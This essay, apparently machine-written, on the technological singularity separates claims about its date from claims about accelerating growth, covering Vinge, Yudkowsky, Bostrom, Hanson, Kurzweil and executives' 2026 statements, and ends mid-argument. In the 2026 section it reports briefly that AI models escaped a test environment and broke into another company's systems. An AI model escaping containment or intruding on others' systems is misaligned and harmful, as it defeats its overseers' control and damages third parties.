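# What the technological singularity thesis claims: a date this century or an ever-rising rate of progress

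## Two claims under one name

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history at which technology, usually machines smarter than people, changes human life so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to it. The name also refers to a pattern of growth in which each improvement in technology helps bring about the next, so that progress keeps accelerating, perhaps without limit. These are separate ideas, though many writers treat them as one, and evidence for one may not support the other.

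The two claims were already mixed in the earliest well-known use of the word. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, for the American Mathematical Society. He recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these made it look as if humanity were approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which life as we know it could not continue.

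Ulam's sentence first describes accelerating progress and then an end to life as people know it. Only the phrase "gives the appearance of approaching" connects the two. He gave no date for that end and no figure for the acceleration, and he did not mention intelligent machines.

The record is also thin. Ulam described the topic of one conversation after the other participant had died, and he did not say which of them came up with the word. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that the first draft was hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. A curve that shoots upward, like 1/x near zero, has a milder kind of singularity. It is unknown whether either man meant the phrase technically, but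 it would be a mistake to read a growth equation into it.

### Timing and rate

The timing claim is that a transformative change, usually the arrival of machines smarter than people, will happen by a stated time. The rate claim is that technological progress speeds up. A timing claim fails if the date passes without the change. A rate claim has no deadline, but it fails if careful measurement shows growth slowing down.

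Someone can hold the timing claim and reject the rate claim. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey of mathematical models by Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes one with no acceleration. In this model, which Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Suppose people score 100 on some invented scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year. The machines catch up after 30 years and keep going. The crossing may still feel sudden. Sandberg, formalising a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, supposes that people are poor at noticing differences between minds far below their own level. Machines that improved steadily would then seem to stand still for decades and leap at the end.

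The reverse position is just as coherent. An economist may believe that technology will grow exponentially, by 2% a year forever, without expecting any particular event on any particular date.

### Three strengths of the rate claim

"Progress speeds up" can mean several things, and they differ enormously in what they imply. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the differences in a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems. In exponential growth, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines it, a quantity A increases in direct proportion to its own size:

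dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

The growth rate is k at the start and k a century later, so the doubling time never changes.

Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, however steep, so its growth rate must rise past every fixed level. Growth that rises from 1% to 2% a year and stays there is not super-exponential, because exponential growth at 3% would eventually overtake it.

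Singular growth is the most extreme form of super-exponential growth. The quantity passes every finite level before some finite date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called an asymptote, and never crosses it. The usual example is the hyperbola C/(T − t), which has its asymptote at T.

Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. The double exponential A₀^(e^t), with A₀ above 1, eventually outgrows every exponential but has a finite value at every date. So the rate claim comes in three strengths: exponential, super-exponential without an asymptote, and singular.

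Doubling times show the difference between them. A quantity that doubles every 2 years is four times its original size after 4 years and about a thousand times after 20. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (2 years, then 1, then 1/2, and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. After the first doubling, 2 of the 4 years remain, and after the second, 1 year remains. The time left always equals the length of the doubling just completed, so there is always room for the next one, which takes half as long.

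Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee this result. Suppose the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, with the nth taking 2/n years. The third and fourth together take more than a year, as do the fifth to eighth, the ninth to sixteenth, and every later group formed by the same pattern. The total time therefore grows without limit, and the curve is roughly a double exponential.

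| Doublings completed | Size, as a multiple of the start | Time taken if every doubling lasts 2 years | Time taken if doublings last 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years | Time taken if doublings last 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 5.9 years | 4 years less 1.4 days |
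| 20 | about 1 million | 40 years | 7.2 years | 4 years less 2 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 60 years | 8.0 years | 4 years less 0.1 seconds |

The two shrinking series are so close for the first three doublings that an observer with three or four data points and ordinary measurement error could not tell the curve with an asymptote from the one without.

Yudkowsky posted the halving series in November 1996 to the Extropians, an early internet mailing list, under the subject line *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He started from Moore's law, the observation that computer power doubles about every two years. He reasoned that once the researchers are programs running on computers, a computer twice as fast lets them do two years of work in one. Computer power would then double every two *subjective* years and go to infinity four years after the machine researchers match human ones. The economist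 Robin Hanson had already argued that getting smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. In his reply, Hanson (1996) also objected that computer power is not the same thing as smartness.

The arithmetic in Yudkowsky's post is fine, but the premise is weak. It assumes that two years of researcher time will always produce another doubling, however many came before. He wrote that a recursive Moore's law could outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty scales, but making faster chips is one of those tasks and could also get harder. The premise also leads to absurd numbers quite soon, since the 30th doubling would have to take about a tenth of a second, including any physical work needed to make the new hardware.

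### What "without bound" leaves open

People often state the rate claim by saying that the rate of progress grows without bound. In one sense, even ordinary exponential growth fits that description. A quantity that starts at 100 units and doubles every two years gains 100 units in the first two years, 200 in the next two, then 400, then 800, and these gains eventually exceed any fixed number. But its growth rate stays at about 41% a year.

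Curves that grow more slowly than an exponential can also rise by ever-larger steps. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by 3, 5, 7 and 9, but their percentage growth falls from 300% for the first step to 56% for the fourth. A writer who shows only that each decade brings more new technology than the last has not shown that growth is exponential or faster.

If "rate" means the growth rate, exponential growth is excluded because its growth rate is constant, but the claim is still ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, the economy reaches infinite output in finite time, which is singular growth. The paper adds that writers who predict a date for the singularity disagree about whether it marks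 the start of a Type I regime or the asymptote itself. In Yudkowsky's series, the two dates that could be called the singularity are four years apart: machine researchers match people in year 0, and computer power goes to infinity in year 4.

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, add a more modest possibility, a permanent step up in the growth rate. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Change is much faster in the centuries after such a step than in those before it, although growth is roughly exponential on both sides. The fact that things change faster now than they used to is therefore rather weak evidence for the stronger rate claims.

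Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on what is being measured. Sandberg describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which world knowledge grows by equal amounts each year while computer performance rises as the exponential of knowledge. Progress in that model is linear if one plots knowledge and exponential if one plots computer speed. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line and a double exponential into a plain exponential, and technology has no natural unit that would settle which scale is right. An asymptote, however, remains after such a change of scale. The logarithm of C/(T − t) still goes to infinity at T, so people who disagree about the scale can agree on whether the curve has an asymptote, provided that their scales have no upper limit.

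### Nine meanings of the word

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature. He does not divide them into claims about timing and claims about rate, but most are fairly clearly one or the other.

| Meaning | What happens | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Rate |
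| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology | Rate, with a cause |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time | Rate, in its singular form |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops accelerating | Rate, but with a slowdown to come |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into being | Event |
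| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee | Event |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans or AI succeed humanity | Event |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Both |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity brings growing payoffs and growing instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Both |

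None of the three event meanings includes a date. "Superintelligence will emerge" becomes a timing claim only when somebody adds "by 2045" or "within thirty years", and that addition needs its own evidence. The prediction horizon is hard to classify because, under Sandberg's definition, either very fast change or a superhuman mind could cause it.

The complexity disaster is probably the least familiar entry. One of Sandberg's examples is a study of cities in which researchers found that wealth and innovation rise more than in proportion to population. A growth equation based on that relationship has an asymptote, but the researchers do not think a city can reach it. In their model, resources run short first and growth turns into collapse, unless an innovation lifts the limit and starts a new cycle. Each new cycle has to come sooner than the last.

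The inflexion point fits poorly in the list because it implies that progress does not keep speeding up. Some years after his post, Yudkowsky argued that it is not a thesis, because a thesis needs premises and consequences and the inflexion point is only a definition.

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception he mentions is the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches an infinite store of information. Ord, writing in 2026, is also unsure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Singular models can still be useful. Sandberg compares them to theories of gravity, whose mathematical singularities physicists take as marks of where a theory stops applying. A hyperbola could describe AI progress well over many orders of magnitude and then fail. Critics who dismiss the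 whole subject because infinity is physically impossible are therefore refuting a claim that almost nobody makes. Their objection does not rule out growth that looks singular for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

Sandberg also argues that past data on population, output or inventions can be evidence for or against an acceleration already under way, but probably cannot confirm or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because both depend on something that has not happened before.

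### Core claims and strong claims

In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found at least three distinct ideas behind the word, which he named Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, seemed to Bostrom to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if superintelligence arrived and progress went vertical but the future turned out to be predictable, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. He considered this a purely verbal question, but worth clearing up so that people do not talk past each other.

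Yudkowsky (2007) drew similar lines. He sorted the field into three schools and gave each of them a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change accelerates because each advance speeds up later ones. Change is therefore faster today than 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, but people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

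Vinge's school is the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress for the last hundred thousand years, and that technology will soon improve on those brains, making the future different in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all. Knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning, knowing what a superhuman mind will do should require being as intelligent as that mind.

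Yudkowsky placed himself in the remaining school, the Intelligence Explosion, with the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that progress runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky did not insist that progress would be smoothly exponential.

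Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support each other. If technology feeds on itself, smarter-than-human minds should come sooner than intuition suggests, and once they exist the feedback gets stronger. The strong claims, however, tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. On the strong Event Horizon view, nobody can make such a prediction. On the strong Intelligence Explosion view, the prediction is wrong because progress will have left the old curve long before then. Those two views also conflict with each other, though he gave no example. A confident forecast that superintelligence will rapidly advance to the limits of physics is a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which the strong Event Horizon view rules out.

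Of these strong claims, absolute unpredictability looks the hardest to defend. Bostrom observed that if nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome, because nobody could foresee how present actions would affect it. He thought some forecasts were quite reasonable, for instance that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

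The strong claim of Accelerating Change matters most for the relation between timing and rate, because it is an attempt to derive a date from a growth curve. The core claim cannot supply a date, because change could be faster now than it was 500 years ago whether superintelligence arrives in ten years, in three hundred, or never. To predict a year, a forecaster needs a curve that stays smooth all the way to the threshold and must also know how high on that curve the threshold lies.

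## The singularity as an event with a date

The simplest way to date the singularity is to treat it as an event and say when it will happen, as Vinge did. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then have reached a kind of singularity, a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The passage, which is the first dated quotation in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, contains no growth curve and doesn't mention accelerating progress. In it, Vinge also complains as a novelist that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear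 war in between to keep the story's world intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave the event a date. He told a NASA symposium that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life, caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He thought this could happen in four ways: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, interfaces could tie people to computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Mostly because of that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.

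Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The two versions don't quite agree, because thirty years from the talk ended in March 2023, whereas the range runs to the end of 2030. The range is the fairer test, since he offered it to remove the ambiguity. Vinge (2010) gave the same years when friends asked whether things were on schedule.

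### What the date rests on

Of the three rate claims, Vinge's date depends only on the weakest, that hardware improves at a constant rate. It also depends on an estimate of how much hardware is enough, which no trend can provide.

Experts in the early 1990s disagreed widely about how close computers were to matching the human brain. Vinge describes a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than was generally believed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years and a factor of ten billion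 about 66. Machines would therefore match the brain's raw power in about 2012 or 2058, depending on how much a single neuron computes.

Vinge wrote that if the gap was that large, there might never be a singularity. In that case, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it rising. People would be left with very powerful machines that never became conscious.

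### Which part is essential

In his 1993 essay, Vinge named two different things as the essence of the singularity. He first named superhumanity, which is an event, and wrote that without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches. Later, in the passage about machines that never wake up, he named the "intellectual runaway", which is a kind of growth.

Vinge had to choose between them five years later, when Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and in his replies Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He considered the near-vertical progress that Bostrom had called Verticality only a plausible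 side effect. He agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something goes infinite, which he had never meant, and he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative. Vinge (2005) repeated in a talk that a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

So Vinge saw the singularity as an event rather than as accelerating growth, and there are good reasons to follow him. A claim about growth depends on which quantity one plots, and people can argue about that choice indefinitely. The arrival of a machine that outthinks everybody would be hard to miss, whichever quantity was plotted. It would also matter even if growth never sped up, because decisions that people now make would pass to the machine.

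One of Vinge's own examples shows how little acceleration the event needs, although he used it for the opposite purpose. In 1998 he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never come. The explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a made-up rule by which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Vinge admitted that the rule was a bungle as it stood, because he had no measure of effectiveness. Suppose there were one. Let H be hardware power, doubling every two years from a starting value H₀, and let E be software effectiveness, with c a positive constant:

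H = H₀ × 2^(t/2), so E = c log H = c log H₀ + (c log 2 / 2) × t

E rises in a straight line, so software eventually passes the human level, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. The logarithm by itself only delays the event. To prevent it, hardware has to stop improving before E reaches that level. Vinge had reason to expect that, because he thought poor software would also hold back radical hardware research. But this is a second assumption, and the conclusion that the event never happens depends mostly on it.

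### Unpredictability without acceleration

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the event comes with an "opaque wall across the future", which science-fiction writers had run into first. They used to set their unknowable futures millions of years away, but by then their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable quite soon. The Long Now Foundation traces the metaphor to physics, quoting Stephen Hawking's remark that at the centre of a black hole the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down.

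Under Sandberg's definition, either very fast change or a superhuman mind can cause the prediction horizon, and writers have used both explanations. Marc Stiegler used the first in a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, six years after the *Omni* piece. He credited the singularity to Vinge and described it as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. Vinge himself used the second explanation. In a 2001 interview that the SF Dictionary also quotes, he said that von Neumann's notion was not quite the same as his, because von Neumann had in mind technology so advanced that the situation became unknowable. For Vinge, the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than humans, so the creative impetus no longer comes from people.

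Either of these explanations can hold without the other. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades, so predictably that engineers planned products around the growth. Conversely, if superhuman machines ran the world economy and kept it growing at 2% a year forever, nothing would accelerate, but people would still have great difficulty foreseeing the machines' next decisions, as they would with Deep Blue's moves.

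Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind that speed alone does not produce. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would arrive at any human insight. Weak superhumanity would make the future unpredictable only because of its speed. A mind running a million times faster than a person's gets through a year of thought in about 32 seconds, and although a patient human could in principle follow each step, nobody could keep pace with all of them. Strong superhumanity would make the future unpredictable without any acceleration, even if the machine thought slowly. Vinge believed that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

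Whether the singularity would block all prediction is disputed. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about it for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list after the written exchange. Hal Finney considered the common analogy that posthumans will be to people as people are to insects, and pointed out that insects predict people fairly well in the few respects that concern them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without understanding human society. People might likewise get some simple things right about beings whose thoughts they could not follow. Bostrom, in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, objected more generally that the thesis that nobody can know anything about these matters is itself a philosophical claim and "would need to be argued for".

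Vinge softened his position. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he found a milder picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is not much deeper than a person and simply has extraordinarily good intuition. By then Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. The milder claim is believable, but it doesn't help date the singularity. A forecaster who expects prediction to fail once superhuman minds exist still has to say when they will exist, and Vinge again relied on hardware to estimate that.

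### A date and a duration

After Vinge softened the claim about unknowability, Hanson thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI may well appear if humanity's descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, and that their world is hard to envision from here. He considered Vinge's view radical because Vinge expects all this so soon.

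This version of the thesis combines two claims. The first is about a date, and holds that superhuman AI will appear within a few decades. The second is about duration, and holds that this AI will then transform itself and the world within a few years. A person can accept either claim without the other, expecting superhuman AI in 2029 followed by a century of gradual adjustment, or in 2300 followed by a transformation that takes only days.

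Vinge argued for the short duration by analogy. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run simulations in their heads, while natural selection works only through animals living and dying. Machines would run such simulations faster still, so progress should speed up accordingly. Hanson read this as a claim that progress gets faster as processors do. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years even though the processors involved, human brains, had not become faster. He also pointed out that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

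Finney replied that there might be a threshold. Computers had perhaps been too weak so far to matter, but within a few decades their total thinking power could exceed that of all human brains, and later exceed it a million times over. Hanson was willing to grant that, but he answered that an economy dominated by computer power would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. Hanson seems right about this. Doubling every two years would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is steady exponential growth, and it would not transform the world in "a month or two (or a day or two)", the interval Vinge mentions in the 1993 essay.

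When pressed on the mailing list, Vinge declined to defend any particular speed. He instead ranked several possibilities by how likely he thought they were that week, and warned that betting on them was foolish. He put a very hard takeoff, starting from vast numbers of small networked computers, first. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Slower routes tied for third. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast "are not part of his concept".

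Hanson's reading is slightly unfair about how soon Vinge expected the singularity. Vinge's first point includes the words "another few years", and he told another commenter that superhuman intelligence is a comforting thought a million years away and an unsettling one in the near historical future. Its nearness was a large part of his argument. But Hanson's reading of how fast it would happen fits everything Vinge wrote afterwards. In the 2005 talk, both a soft and a hard takeoff count as the singularity. In a soft takeoff the transition takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff is over in perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors".

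If a hard takeoff has no precursors, growth figures would look ordinary until the week before it, so ordinary figures are no evidence against one. A soft takeoff would leave plenty to observe, but its date would be a matter of opinion.

Vinge suggested some signs to look for, few of them growth rates. In 1993 he expected automation to replace people in higher and higher-level jobs. In 1998 he added that the singularity was probably on its way if programmers of very powerful systems moved from deterministic engineering to methods resembling biology. He also thought that within ten or fifteen years, animal terms might describe the best systems better than engineering terms. Neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line, arguably fit that description, and they became the leading method in AI around the end of that period. The prediction was rather good, but it was about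 how people would build machines and didn't cover how quickly the machines would improve.

### The declarations of 2026

For most of its history, the timing claim placed the singularity in the future. In 2026, several heads of AI companies began to talk as if it were close or had already begun. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) puts four of their statements in order, and they are about different things.

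| Speaker | Date in 2026 | What he said | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 23 March | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has effectively been achieved | A different event, human-level AI, has already happened |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 20 May | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | The event is ahead and fairly near, with no date |
| Elon Musk | 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | It has begun, with no definition |
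| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 25 July | "we are now, like, in the singularity" | It has begun, with no definition |

Huang belongs in the list only loosely, because AGI, roughly a machine with human-level ability in all areas, could come before the singularity. He has since dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Hassabis described AI agents' current progress as a dress rehearsal. Musk's post came three days before Altman's remark, although The Week dates it a few weeks earlier.

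Altman is the most interesting of the four because he had already written about the subject more carefully. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and added that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI, is a possible cause of faster progress. His later podcast remark about the date was bolder than this modest claim about a mechanism. Neither gives a figure for how fast anything is growing. The timing probably affected how people heard the remark, which came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

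Most of the experts journalists asked did not accept that the event had occurred. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed it either. Russell noted that a month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This reply is telling if Altman meant a closed loop, since someone who expects AI to take over a good part of the research in two years can hardly think the loop has already closed. If he meant the beginning of a soft takeoff, the two statements are compatible, but the starting point of a soft takeoff is debatable by definition, so little in his announcement could be right or wrong.

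Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, answered, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Someone who observes that AI is improving quickly has evidence for some version of the rate claim, but needs a further argument to conclude that a threshold has been crossed.

Bostrom was less sure that anyone would be able to tell when the singularity happened. He thought it might be like falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the horizon, the point of no return, without noticing anything special. Vinge pictured the singularity from outside, as a wall that a writer tries to see past. Bostrom's traveller may see no wall at all, in which case a timing claim could come true without anybody being able to confirm it until much later. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought that current systems lack continual learning,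 the ability to go on learning from experience.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and then tried some definitions himself. If the singularity means an age of abundance, he argued, it has not arrived. Nor has it arrived if it means technological growth accelerating beyond human control, because people could shut the systems off and, he thinks, fail to do so mainly out of greed. He doubted that posterity would ever single out one moment as the singularity, and said that if it did, the moment would not fall in this decade. His prediction about timing is easier to check than anything the executives offered.

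James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of advanced AI, did agree with Altman, citing the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Loss of control is a third criterion, separate from superhuman ability and fast progress, because even a system with limited ability can escape from a badly secured test.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney raised a more basic difficulty. They argued that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, "the moment when machines become smarter than people" may not refer to a particular moment. Vinge's and Bostrom's definitions partly answer this. In 2010 Vinge spoke of creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and Bostrom's superintelligence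 drastically outperforms the best humans in every way, including wisdom and social skills. These definitions set the date as the day the last human advantage disappears. But a machine with superhuman scientific ability and poor social skills could transform the world long before that day.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Numerical predictions need the same care, because people often quote them side by side as if they answered one question. Good wrote in the 1960s that someone would, more probably than not, build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. In the late 1990s, Bostrom gave superintelligence a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years, and in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made the case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil's best-known dates are about 2029 for human-level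 machine intelligence and about 2045 for a merging of human and machine intelligence. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the news outlet Defense One on 19 November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1960s | A machine that far surpasses all human intellectual activities | More likely than not by 2000 | An "intelligence explosion" follows, with no figure |
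| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | "Much more rapid" afterwards, with no figure |
| Bostrom, late 1990s | A system that drastically outperforms the best humans in every way | Over 50% within 40 years | Not part of the forecast |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Not part of the forecast |
| Altman, 2026, as Russell cites him | AI does a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | Not part of the forecast |
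| Marcus, 2026 | A single moment that posterity calls the singularity | Not in this decade | Not part of the forecast |
| Experts in Croxton, 2026 | Superintelligent AI | Possibly as soon as 2027 | A runaway loop is possible |

Good got the date wrong, but that doesn't refute his argument about an intelligence explosion. Altman's milestone is much lower than the others, because an AI could do a fair share of one company's research without being smarter than the researchers, for example by doing the work they find tedious.

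Every event in the table is a level of ability or a change that follows from one. Two forecasters could both say 2033 even if one expected AI to improve at a constant rate until it passed people and the other expected the rate to rise the whole time. To tell their views apart, one would have to ask how much faster technology will advance in the years after the milestone than in the years before it. Vinge's choice between 100 hours and several years comes closest to answering that question, and he treated it as separate from the date.

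The forecasts also differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. "As soon as" 2027 is compatible with 2027, 2040 and never, so nothing that happens next year can refute it. Vinge's window ends in 2030. If that year passes and no machine, network or enhanced human is clearly more intelligent than ordinary people, his timing claim will have failed, even if technology is by then advancing faster than ever.

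## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge began with an event and used a hardware trend to guess when it would happen. Kurzweil begins with acceleration, which he considers the basic fact about technology and about life on Earth generally, and extrapolates from it to date the singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

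His figure fits a simple sum based on his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 20 years' worth of progress for the first decade, 40 for the second, 80 for the third, and 20,460 for the whole century. This overcounts, because each decade reaches that rate only at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. His comparison with the previous century still holds, since either method gives the twenty-first century about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

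The doubling is more doubtful. Nobody has a unit for measuring a year's progress, and the rate can't have been doubling every decade for long. Kurzweil wrote that a paradigm shift, a fundamental change in how people approach a problem, now took only a few years. Suppose it took five years in 2000. Then it would have taken ten years in 1990 and about five million years in 1800, yet Kurzweil himself put it at a century or two for the year 1000. He avoids the contradiction by holding that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so ten years is only the current doubling time. But then the law doesn't specify how fast progress speeds up, and a forecaster has to estimate that from data.

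### Why the curve should keep rising

Kurzweil's main argument is that each stage of an evolutionary process makes the tools for the next. DNA made it possible to record the results of biological experiments, and evolution eventually produced a species that could reason and handle objects. Humans made tools, used them to make better ones, and now use computers to design computers. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of the same process.

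Better tools may not speed up the next stage if each step is also harder than the last, as Hanson argued about intelligence. Kurzweil's answer is that no single technology has to keep improving, because engineers have moved to a new one by the time the old one levels off. Any one method follows an S-curve, with growth that is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method exhausts its potential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and wasn't worried, because he counted integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm in computing. The first four were the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He thought three-dimensional circuits would be the sixth.

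To show that the handovers from one computing technology to the next had worked, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. This is his best evidence because it concerns a measurable quantity. But it covers only four handovers, and the law doesn't explain why a replacement must be ready each time.

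Kurzweil attributes the upward bend to growing investment. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) contrasts the handful of computer projects in the 1940s with an industry whose yearly revenue had passed a trillion dollars.

Good and Yudkowsky think artificial intelligence starts a new feedback loop, whereas Kurzweil thinks the loop has been running since life began and AI keeps it from stalling. He argues that machine intelligence will take over the work before people become unable to keep up, which would otherwise end the acceleration.

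### The equations

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns the argument into mathematics. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a given sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

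This is ordinary exponential growth at the constant rate c₁c₂. He then adds the resources N that people spend on computing, which grow exponentially on their own:

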